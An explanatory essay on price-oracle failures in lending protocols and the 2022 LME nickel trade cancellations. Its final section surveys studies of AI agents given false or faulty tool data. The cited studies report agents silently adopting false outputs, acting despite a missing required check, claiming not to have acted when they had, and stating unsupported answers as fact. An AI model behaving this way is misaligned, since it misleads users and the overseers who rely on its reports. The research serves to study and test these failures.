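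The other weakness appears when the backup feed, Tellor, is already broken. If Chainlink's price then falls by 60%, the code marks both feeds as untrusted and keeps the last good price until both feeds work and roughly agree. If Tellor never recovered, the program would go on valuing ether at its price before the crash, even if Chainlink kept sending correct prices. A 40% fall would not cause this problem, because the code would follow Chainlink.

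Liquity's lending program had a serious flaw in how it used its backup price source, Tellor. Anyone can dispute a price that Tellor publishes, and Tellor then removes it, but Liquity's program took the newest price at once, before anyone had time to object. Liquity's *Tellor Issue and Fix* (2022) explains that an outsider reported the mistake in September 2022, after the developers and their auditors had all missed it. As of that November, the program on the main Ethereum network had never switched to Tellor, so nobody there had lost money, but someone had exploited the flaw on a copy of the blockchain.

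Liquity couldn't change its own code, so Tellor now responds to Liquity's requests with the latest undisputed price that is at least 15 minutes old. Liquity chose 15 minutes by testing different delays on past ether prices. A longer delay gives people more time to dispute a false price, but it also means every liquidation uses an older price.

For more than 17 months, Liquity had a backup that it could not have used safely. An operator can find such problems earlier by occasionally running the agent on its backup source for an hour, with small orders, while the designated source is still working.

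### Liquity's second version

Liquity's second version has no backup price provider. Instead, it has a separate market for each type of collateral and permanently shuts a market if its price feed fails. The technical description treats a feed as failed if it doesn't respond, returns a price of zero, or returns a price that is too old.

A false alarm therefore does much more harm than in the first version, where the program could return to Chainlink. That may explain the longer time limits. The provisional limits were 24 hours for ether's dollar price, which Chainlink was supposed to update at least hourly, and 48 hours for the price in ether of rETH, a token that represents ether deposited with a staking service. Until the limit expires, the program keeps using the old price, and Liquity acknowledges that the program could liquidate healthy loans in the meantime.

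After a shutdown, nobody can open a new loan in that market, but borrowers can still repay. To clear the remaining debt, the program offers anyone $1.01 of collateral for each BOLD, the dollar token it lends. It values the collateral at the last good price. If that price is $2,000 and ether has since fallen to $1,500, the $1.01 of collateral is worth about 76 cents. Few people will accept the offer, so some debt may remain unpaid, without enough collateral to cover it. If ether has risen to $2,500, the offer is worth about $1.26, and the borrowers lose the difference.

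None of the three tests checks whether a price is plausible. A price of zero shuts the market, but a fresh price of one cent would pass. The first version would at least have compared that price with Tellor's. Liquity adds one check for rETH, which has fewer buyers and sellers than ether. It calculates one price from the market and another from the rate at which the token converts into ether, and uses the lower. This protects lenders when one of the two prices is too high, which would otherwise let people borrow more than their collateral is worth, but it doesn't protect borrowers when one is too low.

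### Maker's one-hour delay

Maker, a lending program now called Sky, delays every price, whether or not it looks strange. MakerDAO's *Oracle Security Module (OSM)* describes a queue that holds one price. At each hourly update, the queued price becomes the current price and the program adds a new one to the queue. Anyone watching can see the price that will take effect next.

The delay gives people time to notice a false price, though it doesn't check prices itself. Authorised accounts can then stop the updates or erase the stored prices. According to Sky's *Security Mechanisms*, the company that supplies the feed can also freeze the current price. The delay also lets borrowers who see a lower price in the queue add collateral or repay part of their loans before that price takes effect.

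The wait can be much shorter than an hour. Updates become possible at the start of each clock hour, regardless of when the last one happened. If the network is busy and the 1:00 update doesn't go through until 1:50, the price it reads can take effect at 2:00, ten minutes later. MakerDAO accepted this so that people would know exactly when to check for trouble.

The drawback of this arrangement is that the program always works with old information. How much this matters depends on how much collateral the program requires. If it requires $150 of collateral for every $100 of debt, the collateral's price can fall by a third during the hour's delay before the debt exceeds the collateral. If it requires only $110, a fall of about 9% is enough. A long delay therefore suits a lender with a large safety margin, as it would suit an oil buyer with full tanks.

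The delay also depends on somebody looking. If nobody intervenes, a false price takes effect on schedule.

### Sales at prices that were wrong for the purpose

Compound, another lending program, had a rule for rejecting bad prices in November 2020, but the rule was too loose. Compound accepted prices from the exchange Coinbase only if they were within 20% of a recent average on Uniswap, a market that runs on Ethereum. On 26 November, DAI, the dollar token that Maker issues, traded at about $1.30 on Coinbase. DAI had also risen a little above a dollar on Uniswap, which put $1.30 within the 20% limit.

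Many people had borrowed DAI from Compound, and the false price of $1.30 made their debts suddenly look 30% larger. The program liquidated loans worth roughly $89 million. Borrowers did not lose that whole sum, because each liquidation also cancelled debt, but they gave up too much collateral in exchange. Whoever repaid a debt of 100 DAI received about $140 of the borrower's collateral, which was the $130 the debt counted as plus an 8% bonus, for tokens that cost not much more than $100 elsewhere.

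The trades on Coinbase were real, and observers disagreed about whether anyone had deliberately pushed the price up. Either way, one exchange's price for a few minutes was a poor measure of what the borrowers owed. Liquity's jump test would not have helped, since it ignores any move smaller than a doubling. The case supports using a narrower tolerance for a token that is supposed to be worth a dollar, and a short hold when prices differ between markets.

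Vesu, a lending program on the Starknet blockchain, appeared better protected. An audit by OpenZeppelin (2025) describes price feeds from a provider called Pragma that took the median of several data sources. The number of sources and the age of the data could also be checked. But on 4 September 2026, Pragma briefly sent wrong prices. Whale Alert's *Vesu says faulty Pragma oracle caused $3 million in abnormal liquidations* (2026) reports that Vesu liquidated 47 loans, affecting about $3 million of collateral, or about $64,000 per loan.

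A median fails if most of its inputs are wrong, or if something corrupts the figure after the calculation. Vesu said that its own contracts had worked as intended. That was probably true, since the program was instructed to follow the feed, but it did not help the borrowers. Because the wrong prices lasted only a short time, the case is a good argument for checking a price twice, some minutes apart, before selling anything based on it.

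Checking twice would help less with a mistake in the settings, which stays until someone corrects it. In February 2026 the lending program Moonwell lost $1.78 million after a misconfigured oracle drastically undervalued cbETH, another token that represents ether on deposit. According to OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 had helped write the faulty code. Comparing the first price under the new settings with the last price under the old ones might well have caught the error before anyone lost money.

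Refunding borrowers afterwards is difficult because they may have lost assets other than the mispriced token. When the lending program Venus followed a low oracle price for WBETH, a similar token from the exchange Binance, those handling the refunds first counted 65 liquidations in which the program had seized WBETH. *Affected Users and Repayment* explains why they then widened the definition of an affected user to anyone who held WBETH as collateral and lost any of their assets. A borrower with both WBETH and bitcoin might have lost the bitcoin, because the low WBETH price made the whole loan look unsafe. The new definition covered 49 people.

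### When the safeguard supplied the wrong price

Venus had faced the opposite error in May 2022, when a price was far too high. LUNA, a cryptocurrency that had sold for more than $80 early that month, was becoming worthless. Chainlink's feed for LUNA had a minimum of 10 cents, which was meant to keep out implausibly low values. When the market price fell below that minimum on 12 May, the feed stopped at $0.107, its last value above the minimum, while the market price kept falling to about one cent.

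Venus kept lending against LUNA at a price of $0.107. Borrowers deposited about 230 million LUNA, which the program valued at nearly $25 million although it was worth about $2.3 million on the market. They borrowed around $13.5 million and had no reason to repay it. Venus put its loss at about $11.2 million, which matches the difference between the loans and the collateral's market value.

The minimum worked like a range check that rejects negative oil prices. Refusing a value below 10 cents was defensible, since such a value might have been a fault. The damage came because Chainlink left the old price in place for other programs to use as if it were current, and Venus didn't detect the fault. A warning label, like the one on US stock quotations that an exchange can't update, could have prevented this.

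The case supports Liquity's second policy, closing the market, but only with a much shorter time limit. Four hours is a long time in a crash, and a 24-hour limit would have been useless. A price that doesn't move while every other market is crashing should raise suspicion within minutes.

A ceiling can fail in the same way. Aave, one of the largest lending programs, accepts wstETH as collateral, a token whose value in ether rises slowly as it earns interest. To prevent anyone from inflating that value, Aave limits how fast it can grow:

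highest accepted rate = recorded rate + permitted growth per day × days since the record

The recorded date must be the date when the recorded rate applied. Suppose one wstETH was worth 1.18 ether a year ago and is worth 1.21 today. If the program combines the old rate with today's date, it allows no growth and values the token at 1.18 ether, about 2.5% too low.

The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) reports that Aave wrongly liquidated about 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts on 10 March 2026. The price it used was only 2.85% too low, which few people would find implausible, but the error was enough to push borrowers near their limit over it. If a program liquidates loans above 95% of the collateral's value, a debt of $93 is safe against $100 of collateral. At the reduced price, the same collateral counts as $97.15 and the limit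 drops to about $92.30, so the program liquidates the loan.

Aave arranged compensation. The price ceiling was meant to stop people from borrowing too much, and a value slightly too low does little harm when used for that. But Aave also used the capped price to decide whose collateral to sell, where the same error is expensive. This case suggests that a lending program should treat a capped price as a reason to refuse new loans, but should seek further confirmation before selling collateral.

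### Two tokens that were supposed to hold their value

In autumn 2025, some lending programs ignored market prices for certain tokens. This saved their users a lot of money in October, but in November it left lenders with collateral worth a fraction of its recorded value.

Ethena issues USDe, a token designed to be worth a dollar. On 10 October, when the cryptocurrency market fell suddenly, USDe dropped to about 65 cents on Binance. It stayed close to a dollar on other large markets, and Ethena continued to redeem it. Aave valued USDe as if it were USDT, a larger dollar token, rather than using Binance's price, so the drop on Binance did not trigger liquidations of loans backed by USDe.

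Binance valued its customers' collateral at the price on its own market, and liquidated many of them. It later paid about $283 million to compensate customers who had pledged USDe or either of two other tokens. Aave's fixed value for USDe cost its lenders nothing that day, but it had put them at risk, because Aave would have kept valuing USDe at a dollar even if Ethena had run out of money.

That is roughly what happened with xUSD. Its issuer, Stream Finance, took in dollar tokens and invested them, partly through outside managers. In early November it announced that one of those managers had lost about $93 million, and it stopped withdrawals. The price of xUSD fell by more than half within about a day and did not recover.

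Several lending markets on the platforms Euler and Morpho had fixed the value of xUSD near Stream's own figure. They therefore did not register the fall in its price, and they liquidated nobody. Borrowers who had pledged xUSD had little reason to repay loans worth more than their collateral, and lenders who tried to withdraw found that other people had already borrowed the money. Analysts who traced the loans put the debts connected with Stream at about $285 million. The fixed price is to blame for only part of that sum, since Stream would have lost the $93 million whatever price the lenders used.

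A market price would have revealed the problem sooner, but it might not have saved the lenders. A program can only recover money by liquidation if somebody wants to buy the collateral, and hardly anyone wanted xUSD by then. Steakhouse, a firm that manages lending pools, had described the dilemma in June 2025, writing that market-based prices are closer to the truth but "often thinly traded and can be manipulated", as quoted in The Defiant's *Pendle Oracle Move Liquidates $36 Million*.

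Other evidence would have distinguished these two cases, though the size of the fall would not have. USDe was cheap on one exchange and its issuer was still redeeming it, whereas xUSD was cheap everywhere and its issuer had announced a loss and halted redemptions. A fixed value of one dollar makes sense only while holders can exchange the token for a dollar, so an operator could have the program use that value while redemptions continue and stop lending when they stop.

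Steakhouse Financial's *MetaOracle (Deviation Timelock)* describes a program that reads a preferred price and a backup, and measures the gap between them as a fraction of their average. If the preferred price is fixed at $1 and the backup gives the market price of 65 cents, the gap is 0.35 / 0.825, or 42%. When the gap is too large, anyone may start a countdown, and the program can switch to the backup only when the countdown ends. It must wait again before it returns to the preferred price.

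With a wait of several hours, USDe's price on Binance would have recovered before the switch, while xUSD's would still have been low. But anyone holding xUSD could have borrowed against it at full value during those hours. A lender can prevent this by refusing new loans as soon as the two prices diverge, and using the wait only to delay selling collateral that borrowers have already pledged.

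## Fixed limits or discretion: the cancelled nickel trades of 2022

A lending program can respond only to failures that somebody described in its code beforehand. The London Metal Exchange (LME), the world's main market for industrial metals, has a much broader power. Its Trading Regulation 22 lets it cancel any trade where it "considers it appropriate", though the courts read this as applying only in exceptional cases. On 8 March 2022 the exchange used this power to cancel about $12 billion of nickel trades because it decided that the trades, though real, no longer reflected an orderly market. Nobody claimed that the prices were typing errors or that the data was wrong.

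*Elliott Associates L.P. v The London Metal Exchange* (Swift and Bright, 2023), the first High Court judgment in the lawsuit over the cancelled trades, sets out the events. On Monday 7 March, the price of nickel for delivery in three months rose 69%, to just under $50,000 a tonne. That was nearly five times the next largest daily move in twenty years. The exchange attributed the rise to fears that sanctions on Russia would cut supplies, and kept the market open. Early on Tuesday the price more than doubled, reaching $101,365 at 06:08 before falling back to about $80,000.

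Matthew Chamberlain, the exchange's chief executive, woke at about 05:30 and searched on his phone for news that could explain the rise. He found none, and by 05:50 he had decided the market was disorderly. The exchange suspended nickel trading at 08:15. At 12:05 it announced it was cancelling every nickel trade made since midnight.

### The margin calls

The danger came from firms that had promised to deliver nickel later at a fixed price. A firm that has promised 100 tonnes at $30,000 a tonne stands to lose $5 million if nickel rises to $80,000. LME Clear, a sister company of the exchange, guarantees every trade, so it demands deposits, called margin, from the exchange's member firms to cover such losses. The member firms trade for themselves and for clients.

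On Monday LME Clear had called for about $7 billion. Three members paid late, and one still owed money at the end of the day. At 07:24 on Tuesday, a spreadsheet showed that LME Clear would need another $19.75 billion by 09:00 if it used a price of about $80,000. LME Clear expected at least five members to default. The exchange later said seven or more were at risk, according to Insurance Journal's *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades* (2023).

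LME Clear takes over a member's trades if the member defaults. If members had defaulted, it would have had to buy nickel to cover their promises, which would have raised the price and caused more defaults. Adrian Farnham, LME Clear's chief executive, called this a "death spiral", and Males (2024), the judge who wrote the appeal ruling in *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange*, adopted the phrase. Males also pointed out that the spiral could not begin until nickel trading reopened, which the executives do not seem to have considered. They still had a reason to hurry, because other metals were trading as usual and a member close to default could keep making deals in them.

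At least 25 executives discussed four options in a remote meeting that began at 09:00 and lasted 52 minutes.

| Option | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Keep the trades and base margin on that morning's prices | Several members would probably default |
| Keep the trades and base margin on Monday's closing price | LME Clear might hold too little money if a member defaulted |
| Keep the trades but change their prices | The traders might never have agreed to the new prices |
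| Cancel the trades | Sellers would lose their profits |

The second option was the most serious alternative to cancellation. The extra margin would have been $750 million according to the High Court, or $570 million according to the Court of Appeal. Either figure is less than 4% of $19.75 billion, so defaults would have been much less likely, although members were already short of cash. Farnham's stronger objection, which both courts accepted, was that LME Clear could have faced claims based on prices of up to $100,000 while holding deposits based on $48,078.

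### Why midnight

Nobody who spoke at the meeting thought it was possible to say when trading had become disorderly on Tuesday. So Chamberlain went back to Monday's close, the last point at which he considered the market sound.

Oddly, this meant that nickel trades at up to $55,000 on Monday stood, while a sale at $50,000 soon after 1 a.m. on Tuesday was void.

Chamberlain's test was whether anything that affected the value of physical nickel could explain the price. Monday's market may have failed that test too. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, later investigated the exchange, and its *Final Notice* (2025) quotes messages from Monday evening. A board member asked why nickel had risen 66% while aluminium had fallen 3%, even though Russia is a large producer of both. A manager replied that the threat of sanctions explained only the first 10% to 15% of the rise,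 and that the rest came from firms buying nickel contracts to get out of their earlier promises to deliver.

An independent review later reached much the same conclusion. Tsingshan, a Chinese industrial user of nickel, and several other firms had bet on lower prices. As the price rose, they had to buy, which raised it further. Much of this betting was in private deals that the exchange could not see. Chamberlain did not know on Tuesday morning that a squeeze was under way, although newspapers had reported on Tsingshan's position.

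He did not consult the traders who would lose out if the trades were cancelled, but he did hear from members who feared the margin calls. One member emailed a board member at 06:30 to say that the exchange now had to cancel the trades.

### The case against the exchange

Elliott, a hedge fund, had decided in 2021 that nickel would become more expensive and bought the right to buy it at $23,000 to $27,000 a tonne. It arranged its sales between 04:23 and 08:07 on Tuesday, and claimed that the cancellation cost it $456 million in profit. Jane Street, a trading firm, claimed about $15 million. Neither firm objected to the suspension.

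The two firms argued that the market had been working, because traders could place orders, the system matched them, and the prices were published. Firms that have bet on a fall often have to buy when prices rise, and a former LME manager testified for the two firms that this is routine and does not make a market disorderly. They argued that Chamberlain would have found an economic explanation if he had looked for one. They also said that the exchange could cancel trades only under a published policy and should have heard from them first.

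As a fallback, they proposed cancelling only the trades made after the market became disorderly. Their lawyer suggested dating the disorder either from when the price passed about $60,300, 20% above the previous close, or from 04:49, when staff switched off the exchange's automatic price limits. The price crossed $60,000 at about 04:49, so the two cut-offs are nearly the same. Either would have preserved Jane Street's earliest trades but only the trades from Elliott's first 26 minutes.

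### What the courts decided

The High Court rejected every claim in November 2023. It was reviewing whether the exchange had acted lawfully, so it asked whether a reasonable exchange could have made this decision, even if other decisions might also have been reasonable. The judges, Swift and Bright, found no settled definition of an orderly market, but they compared Chamberlain to a zoologist, who can recognise an elephant without hearing evidence about it. His approach was also consistent with guidance from the international body of securities regulators, which lists an accurate relationship between a futures price and the underlying commodity as one sign of an orderly market.

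They also gave weight to the urgency and to the fact that Elliott and Jane Street had chosen to trade under the exchange's rules. Chamberlain would have learned nothing new by consulting them, because each side would have argued for its own interests.

Elliott appealed and lost in October 2024, but the Court of Appeal corrected parts of the reasoning. It held that Elliott had not accepted weaker legal protection by agreeing to the rules, and that the court, rather than the exchange, had to decide whether the procedure was fair. Males found it fair because the 08:15 notice had warned that the exchange might reverse trades, which gave traders nearly four hours to object. This is generous to the exchange, because Chamberlain made his decision at the meeting that ended at about 09:52, and more than half of that time came afterwards.

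Males held that the exchange did not need the missing policy, because exceptional circumstances are hard to define in advance and trying to define them may even be undesirable. In his view, knowing about the squeeze would only have confirmed that the market was disorderly. The judgment called the price movement "a once in a generation event", as quoted in Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit*.

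Elliott could win damages only by showing that the exchange had unlawfully interfered with its property. The High Court held that Elliott's unfinished trades were not property. The Court of Appeal disagreed, but Elliott still lost because the trades had always been subject to the exchange's power to cancel them, as Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide* explains.

### The limits that staff switched off

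The exchange had fixed limits that morning. One restricted the price gap between consecutive trades, and a wider one restricted how far the price could move within a set period. Before 7 March, the wider limit had never blocked a trade in any metal.

A team in Hong Kong, usually two people, monitored trading from 1 a.m. to 7:30 a.m. London time. Their managers had trained them to look for typing errors and runaway programs, and to let intentional trades through. Nobody had told them that senior staff had spent Monday afternoon discussing whether to cap the price or suspend trading. As the price rose, the team widened the limits and sent routine warnings to mailboxes that nobody read at night. Traders kept complaining that the system was rejecting their orders, and at 4:49 a.m. the team switched the limits off.

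In the next 79 minutes the price rose by $41,365. The wider limit, which staff had already raised from $2,350 to $6,000, would have allowed a rise of $6,000 an hour, or roughly $8,000 in that time. The price would then have been about $68,000 at 06:08, if nobody had widened the limit again. If margin rises in proportion to the price, the call at $68,000 would have been about $12 billion, still far more than Monday's. The limits would have reduced the crisis without preventing it.

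Chamberlain learned that the limits were off only after he had cancelled the trades. The High Court thought this odd but unimportant. It accepted evidence from the exchange's chief operating officer that traders could get a genuine order through by confirming it with staff, so the limits would have caused only short delays. The FCA concluded instead that switching off the limits let the price rise much faster than it otherwise could have. The FCA's view is more convincing because it had interviewed the staff involved and because, according to Markets Media's *First FCA enforcement and fine against a recognised investment exchange*, the exchange has since accepted that its price rose faster as a result.

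The FCA fined the exchange £9.2 million, after a discount for settling early, for inadequate controls and training. It was the regulator's first enforcement action against a British exchange. The fine did not change the courts' rulings on the cancellation.

### Fixed limits after all

On Monday afternoon an exchange committee had considered a daily cap on the nickel price. The committee feared that a cap would block a genuine price move, and wanted more work on the rules first. Twenty hours later the exchange cancelled the trades. When nickel trading resumed on 16 March, it had a daily limit of 5% in either direction, which the exchange widened to 15% over the following days.

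If the 15% limit had applied from Friday's close of $28,919, nickel could have reached about $33,300 on Monday and $38,200 on Tuesday. The committee's worry was still reasonable. If nickel had really been worth $50,000, the price would have taken four days to get there, and firms that urgently needed to buy might have found nobody willing to sell in the meantime.

The exchange also began requiring weekly reports of large private positions, and in 2023 it announced improvements to its price limits and live monitoring. The regulator has issued its own rules on the risks from private positions. The reporting requirement and the regulator's rules address the cause of the squeeze, whereas a price limit only slows its effects.

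The case for discretion is that someone had to be able to act on a danger the rules had missed. No existing threshold would have dealt with Tuesday's trades. The US rules for cancelling trades, for example, use percentages measured from the last sale, and most of these trades were probably close to the one before. A limit measured from Monday's close would have worked better, but the exchange did not have one.

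Because of that freedom, traders can't tell which of their deals will survive. Elliott said the High Court's ruling raised "fundamental questions" for anyone who trades on British exchanges, according to The Independent's *US hedge fund loses £360m legal challenge against London Metal Exchange*. Elliott was defending its own profits, but the market also needed its sales. The independent review found that too few traders had been willing to sell as the price rose. If sellers expect an exchange to cancel their most profitable trades, even fewer will sell in the next squeeze, much as the 60% cut-off after the flash crash gave buyers a reason to stay away.

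Every cancellation also benefits somebody. Firms that had bought nickel at $90,000 no longer had to pay for it, so they had a reason to lobby for the decision. The exchange's sister company, LME Clear, benefited too, since it would have had to cover the defaults. The Court of Appeal found that the exchange had acted for the market as a whole, and nothing in the evidence contradicts that. But traders who lost out from the cancellation have little reason to trust the decision when the exchange's sister company stood to lose money without it.

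### Making discretion acceptable

People accept discretion more easily when they know who holds it. Both courts could examine Chamberlain's reasoning because the exchange's board had delegated the power to him. Even so, the claimants were unsure at first whether the exchange or LME Clear had made the decision, and the notice carried another executive's name. The exchange had no rule on who could switch off the price limits, so two junior employees did it without asking.

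The decision-maker should also publish the reasons immediately. The cancellation notice described the events as unprecedented and mentioned the need for an orderly market, but left out the margin calls and the expected defaults. Traders who know the actual reasons can judge whether they would apply next time, which restores some of the predictability they lose without a fixed limit.

Finally, someone independent has to review the decision afterwards, and that review depends on the records they can inspect. Nobody took formal notes of Tuesday's meetings. The exchange had no reliable log of its price limits, and it took more than two months to tell the regulator that they had been turned off. The High Court based its view of the limits on evidence from the exchange's witnesses.

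An operator can meet these conditions more easily than an exchange can. The oil-buying agent could be allowed to hold any order it finds suspicious, even if the price is within its limits, as long as it immediately sends its reasons to a named purchasing manager. A program outside the agent's control would log each reading and each hold, and someone other than the manager would check the log every month. The agent should not be able to loosen its own limits. If it could, a run of rejected orders might lead it to do as the Hong Kong team did and loosen them because they were getting in the way of its job.

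## How AI agents treat false data from their tools

Letting its agent hold suspicious orders helps the manufacturer only if the agent recognises false data and acts on its doubts. Researchers test this by secretly changing what a tool returns and recording what the agent does next. Results range from experiments where agents nearly always recover to ones where they nearly always repeat the falsehood. The outcome depends mainly on how long the false data lasts and whether the agent can check it some other way.

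### Search results, summaries and sums

Yang and colleagues ran the broadest test, with 14 models and three tools. They mainly measured the adoption rate, which is how often an agent includes planted false data in its final answer.

The first tool was web search, which agents used to look up the answers to 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to support a wrong answer. For the question of who is chancellor of Germany, the rewritten results named Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor.

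The second tool was a sub-agent, another AI model that summarises documents for the agent. The experimenters replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one.

The third was a code executor, which runs short programs that the agent writes. Agents used it for 300 calculations, and the experimenters multiplied or divided every number it returned by a factor between 1.01 and 2. They also reversed the sign in half of the problems. For example, the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5 is about 7.05, but a tool that multiplies its results by 1.2 would return 8.46.

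| Tool | Adoption rate | Adoption rate where the model knew the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

An agent that knows nothing about a question has good reason to follow its tool, even when the tool is wrong. For the last column, Yang and colleagues therefore asked each model the same questions three times without the tool and kept only those it got right at least twice. The four GPT models did 85% to 94% of the sums correctly by themselves, but when the tool gave a wrong number for those sums, they adopted it 49% to 60% of the time.

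Models varied widely around the averages. When the code executor returned false results, Muse Glimmer-30B adopted 5% of them and GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60%. No model resisted false data from all three tools.

Agents were best at rejecting errors that a simple program could also catch. They adopted 12.6% of unrelated answers in search results, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, but 36.9% of invented answers that looked like names. They adopted 15% of wrong numbers with a reversed sign, but 56% of those with the correct sign. A price of $850 for oil that costs $1,000 has the correct sign, and its error is well within the range the experimenters used.

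This was a severe test, because agents could not find the true answer by checking with the same tool. The experimenters removed the true answer from the search results, so another search would bring up more support for the false one. The code executor applied the same factor to every number within a problem, so repeating a calculation gave the same wrong result. An agent could still have detected the code executor's fault by having it compute 1 + 1, since a tool that adds 20% would return 2.4.

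Harder tasks did not make agents more careful. Yang and colleagues gave six models problems that required looking up a fact and then calculating with it. The models solved more than 98% of the problems with correct data, but 20% to 26% when both tools returned false data.

In another test, a sub-agent read a long document and the main agent used its report to answer a four-choice question. The main agents adopted 95% of the false claims in the reports. Following the reports was sensible, because the main agents could not read the documents themselves and got only 40% of the questions right without a report, compared with 25% for guessing.

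### Noticing the error and repeating it

When agents in the search and code experiments adopted false data, they warned the user in 4.2% of their answers. Most of those warnings came from Muse Glimmer-30B, which warned the user in about half of the search runs where it adopted false data. The rate for the other agents was 1.5%.

The agents' written reasoning shows that many had noticed a problem. Two Qwen models, which supply their full reasoning, mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the code-executor runs where they adopted a false result, and wrote down the correct number in 73% and 64%. The smaller model warned the user in none of its 355 such runs, and the larger in 12 of 173. Some of the conflicts concerned rounding or formatting, so the 88% and 96% figures overstate how often the models doubted the number itself. GPT and Gemini models supply only summaries of their reasoning, which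 may omit doubts.

The instructions to solve the problem with the tool and end with a single number may explain part of this behaviour, but they did not rule out a warning.

Agents also struggle to stop when two sources disagree. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks, each with a sound version and a version with a single defect that should make the agent stop or ask. In one pair, the agent has to confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. In the defective version, the file is labelled 2024 but the official registry lists 2025. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it completes the sound version and stops on the defective one, so an agent that always proceeds or always stops scores zero. Acting at random scores at most 25%.

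Seventeen models averaged 28% on conflicting evidence, the hardest of eight kinds of defect. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 40%. On tool failures, the models averaged 56%, and GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 76%. The scores for conflicting evidence are based on the assumption that the agent should stop when it finds a conflict. If an operator had told the agent to treat the file's label as authoritative, someone who favors relying on the designated source would want the agent to continue.

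Most of the agents that should have stopped had enough information to do so. When a defect appeared only after work had begun, 74% of failures came after the problem had appeared in a tool's output. In one task, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required check was unavailable, then transferred $500 anyway. In 2.6% of the defective tasks, the agent acted and then claimed that it had not. Agents were no more likely to stop when a task required a change, such as deleting a file, than when it required only a report.

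### The same wrong number from a user

Yang and colleagues also gave six of their models the same false information in a user's message instead of through a tool. The change made little difference for search results and summaries, but for calculations the models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers from the code executor and only 1.8% of those from a user.

The gap is more likely to come from delegation than from models trusting tools far more than people, because that trust should have produced a similar gap in the search results. The models could do these sums themselves. When a user supplied a number, the model had no tool and did the calculation. When it had the tool, it delegated the work and had no result of its own to compare. Yang and colleagues point out that the two set-ups differed in more than where the number came from, so the experiment can't establish the cause. If delegation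 is the cause, an agent might do better if it had to write down its own estimate before reading the tool's.

Waqas, Golthi and colleagues (2025), in *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance*, found that models followed wrong advice from a confident user more often than from a tool. They tested 11 models, all small by current standards, on office-style tasks that take several exchanges. In some runs the user recommended the wrong function, and in others a false policy note in a tool's output recommended it. Models called the wrong function 36.3% of the time when the user sounded confident, 27.7% when the user sounded unsure, and 27.8% when the note came from a tool.

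The two studies measured different things. A user has some authority to direct an agent's actions, and the agent can comply without believing anything false, but the user has no authority over arithmetic, such as whether a logarithm is 8.46. In the study by Waqas and colleagues, models sometimes made the unwanted call and still finished the task correctly, so a test that checks only the final result would miss the call.

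### One false result or many

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that received false data with agents whose tool returned nothing useful. Only the tool's output differed. The main test used questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page, and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the correct one.

| Agent and measure | Correct data | No data | False data |
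|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, answer score | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o, answer score | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a calculator, problems solved | 83% | 52% | 14% |

The agents did far worse with false data than from memory. If a search tool returns only correct data on some questions and only false data on the rest, these scores imply that Qwen2.5-7B benefits from having the tool as long as the tool is wrong on fewer than 56% of questions. For GPT-4o, the threshold is 21%, because it answers more questions correctly from memory and false data can make those answers wrong.

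The agents may not have believed the false data. It consisted of paragraphs from pages they had not asked for, and GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its 8 permitted steps, apparently because it kept searching until it ran out. An agent with a rule for giving up on a tool might have answered from memory and scored closer to 52.7.

When only the first search was misleading and later ones were accurate, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, most of the way back to 44.8. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports similar recoveries. The researchers took runs in which agents had answered correctly, replaced one important tool output with a bad one, and let the agents continue with unaltered tools. They altered 3,175 runs across three models, and 87.5% of the runs they judged still ended in the right answer.

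This result is compatible with the 68% adoption rate for search because the experiments gave agents very different chances to correct false data. The ICML study used only questions that the agent had already answered correctly, and accurate information was one search away. In the search experiment by Yang and colleagues, no further search could help. If an oil-buying agent's feed shows one false price and then recovers, the agent can get the right price by checking again, like the agent in the ICML study. If the feed freezes or an engineer switches it to euros, checking again won't help, and the agent needs another source.

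In 54.8% of the judged runs, the agent recovered and reached the right answer but never acknowledged that the earlier evidence was wrong. When this happens, nobody learns that the tool is faulty. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or irrelevant, but usually didn't notice when fluent text was wrong.

An agent may also already have the evidence it needs to check a tool's output. *ToolGate* (2026) studied agents that use tools to interpret images. In 309 cases, the agent had the right answer before it called a tool that returned a wrong output. It switched to a wrong answer in 43 of those cases, or 13.9%. That is much lower than the 56.4% for search, probably because the agent could still look at the image.

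### Missing data and confident answers

Tools also fail by returning errors or only part of the data. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and made one tool fail in nine ways. The agents found the right answer in 46% of the 2,100 runs with a fault, often by another method. In 37% of these runs they honestly reported that they had no result, and in 17% they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact.

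Truncated data led to wrong answers most often, at a rate of 38%. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call such answers fabrications, although this agent added up the rows it had. In the terms of the oil buyer example, it missed a fault. The real rate is probably higher, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, truncation didn't change the tool's output.

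When a tool refused access, the agents gave a false answer only 15% of the time and usually said they could not get the data. To check that the content of the tool's output was causing the false answers, Kaynar and colleagues made the same tool fail at the same point and varied only what it returned.

| What the tool returned | Right answer | False answer | Honest report of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
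| Misleading partial data | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| A valid but empty result | 56% | 20% | 25% |
| A statement that the data was unavailable | 60% | 16% | 24% |

Agents gave up about equally often in all three cases, but the clear refusal led more of them to find the answer elsewhere. A price feed that reports "no price available" during a fault is therefore much safer than one that repeats its last value, as the LUNA feed did.

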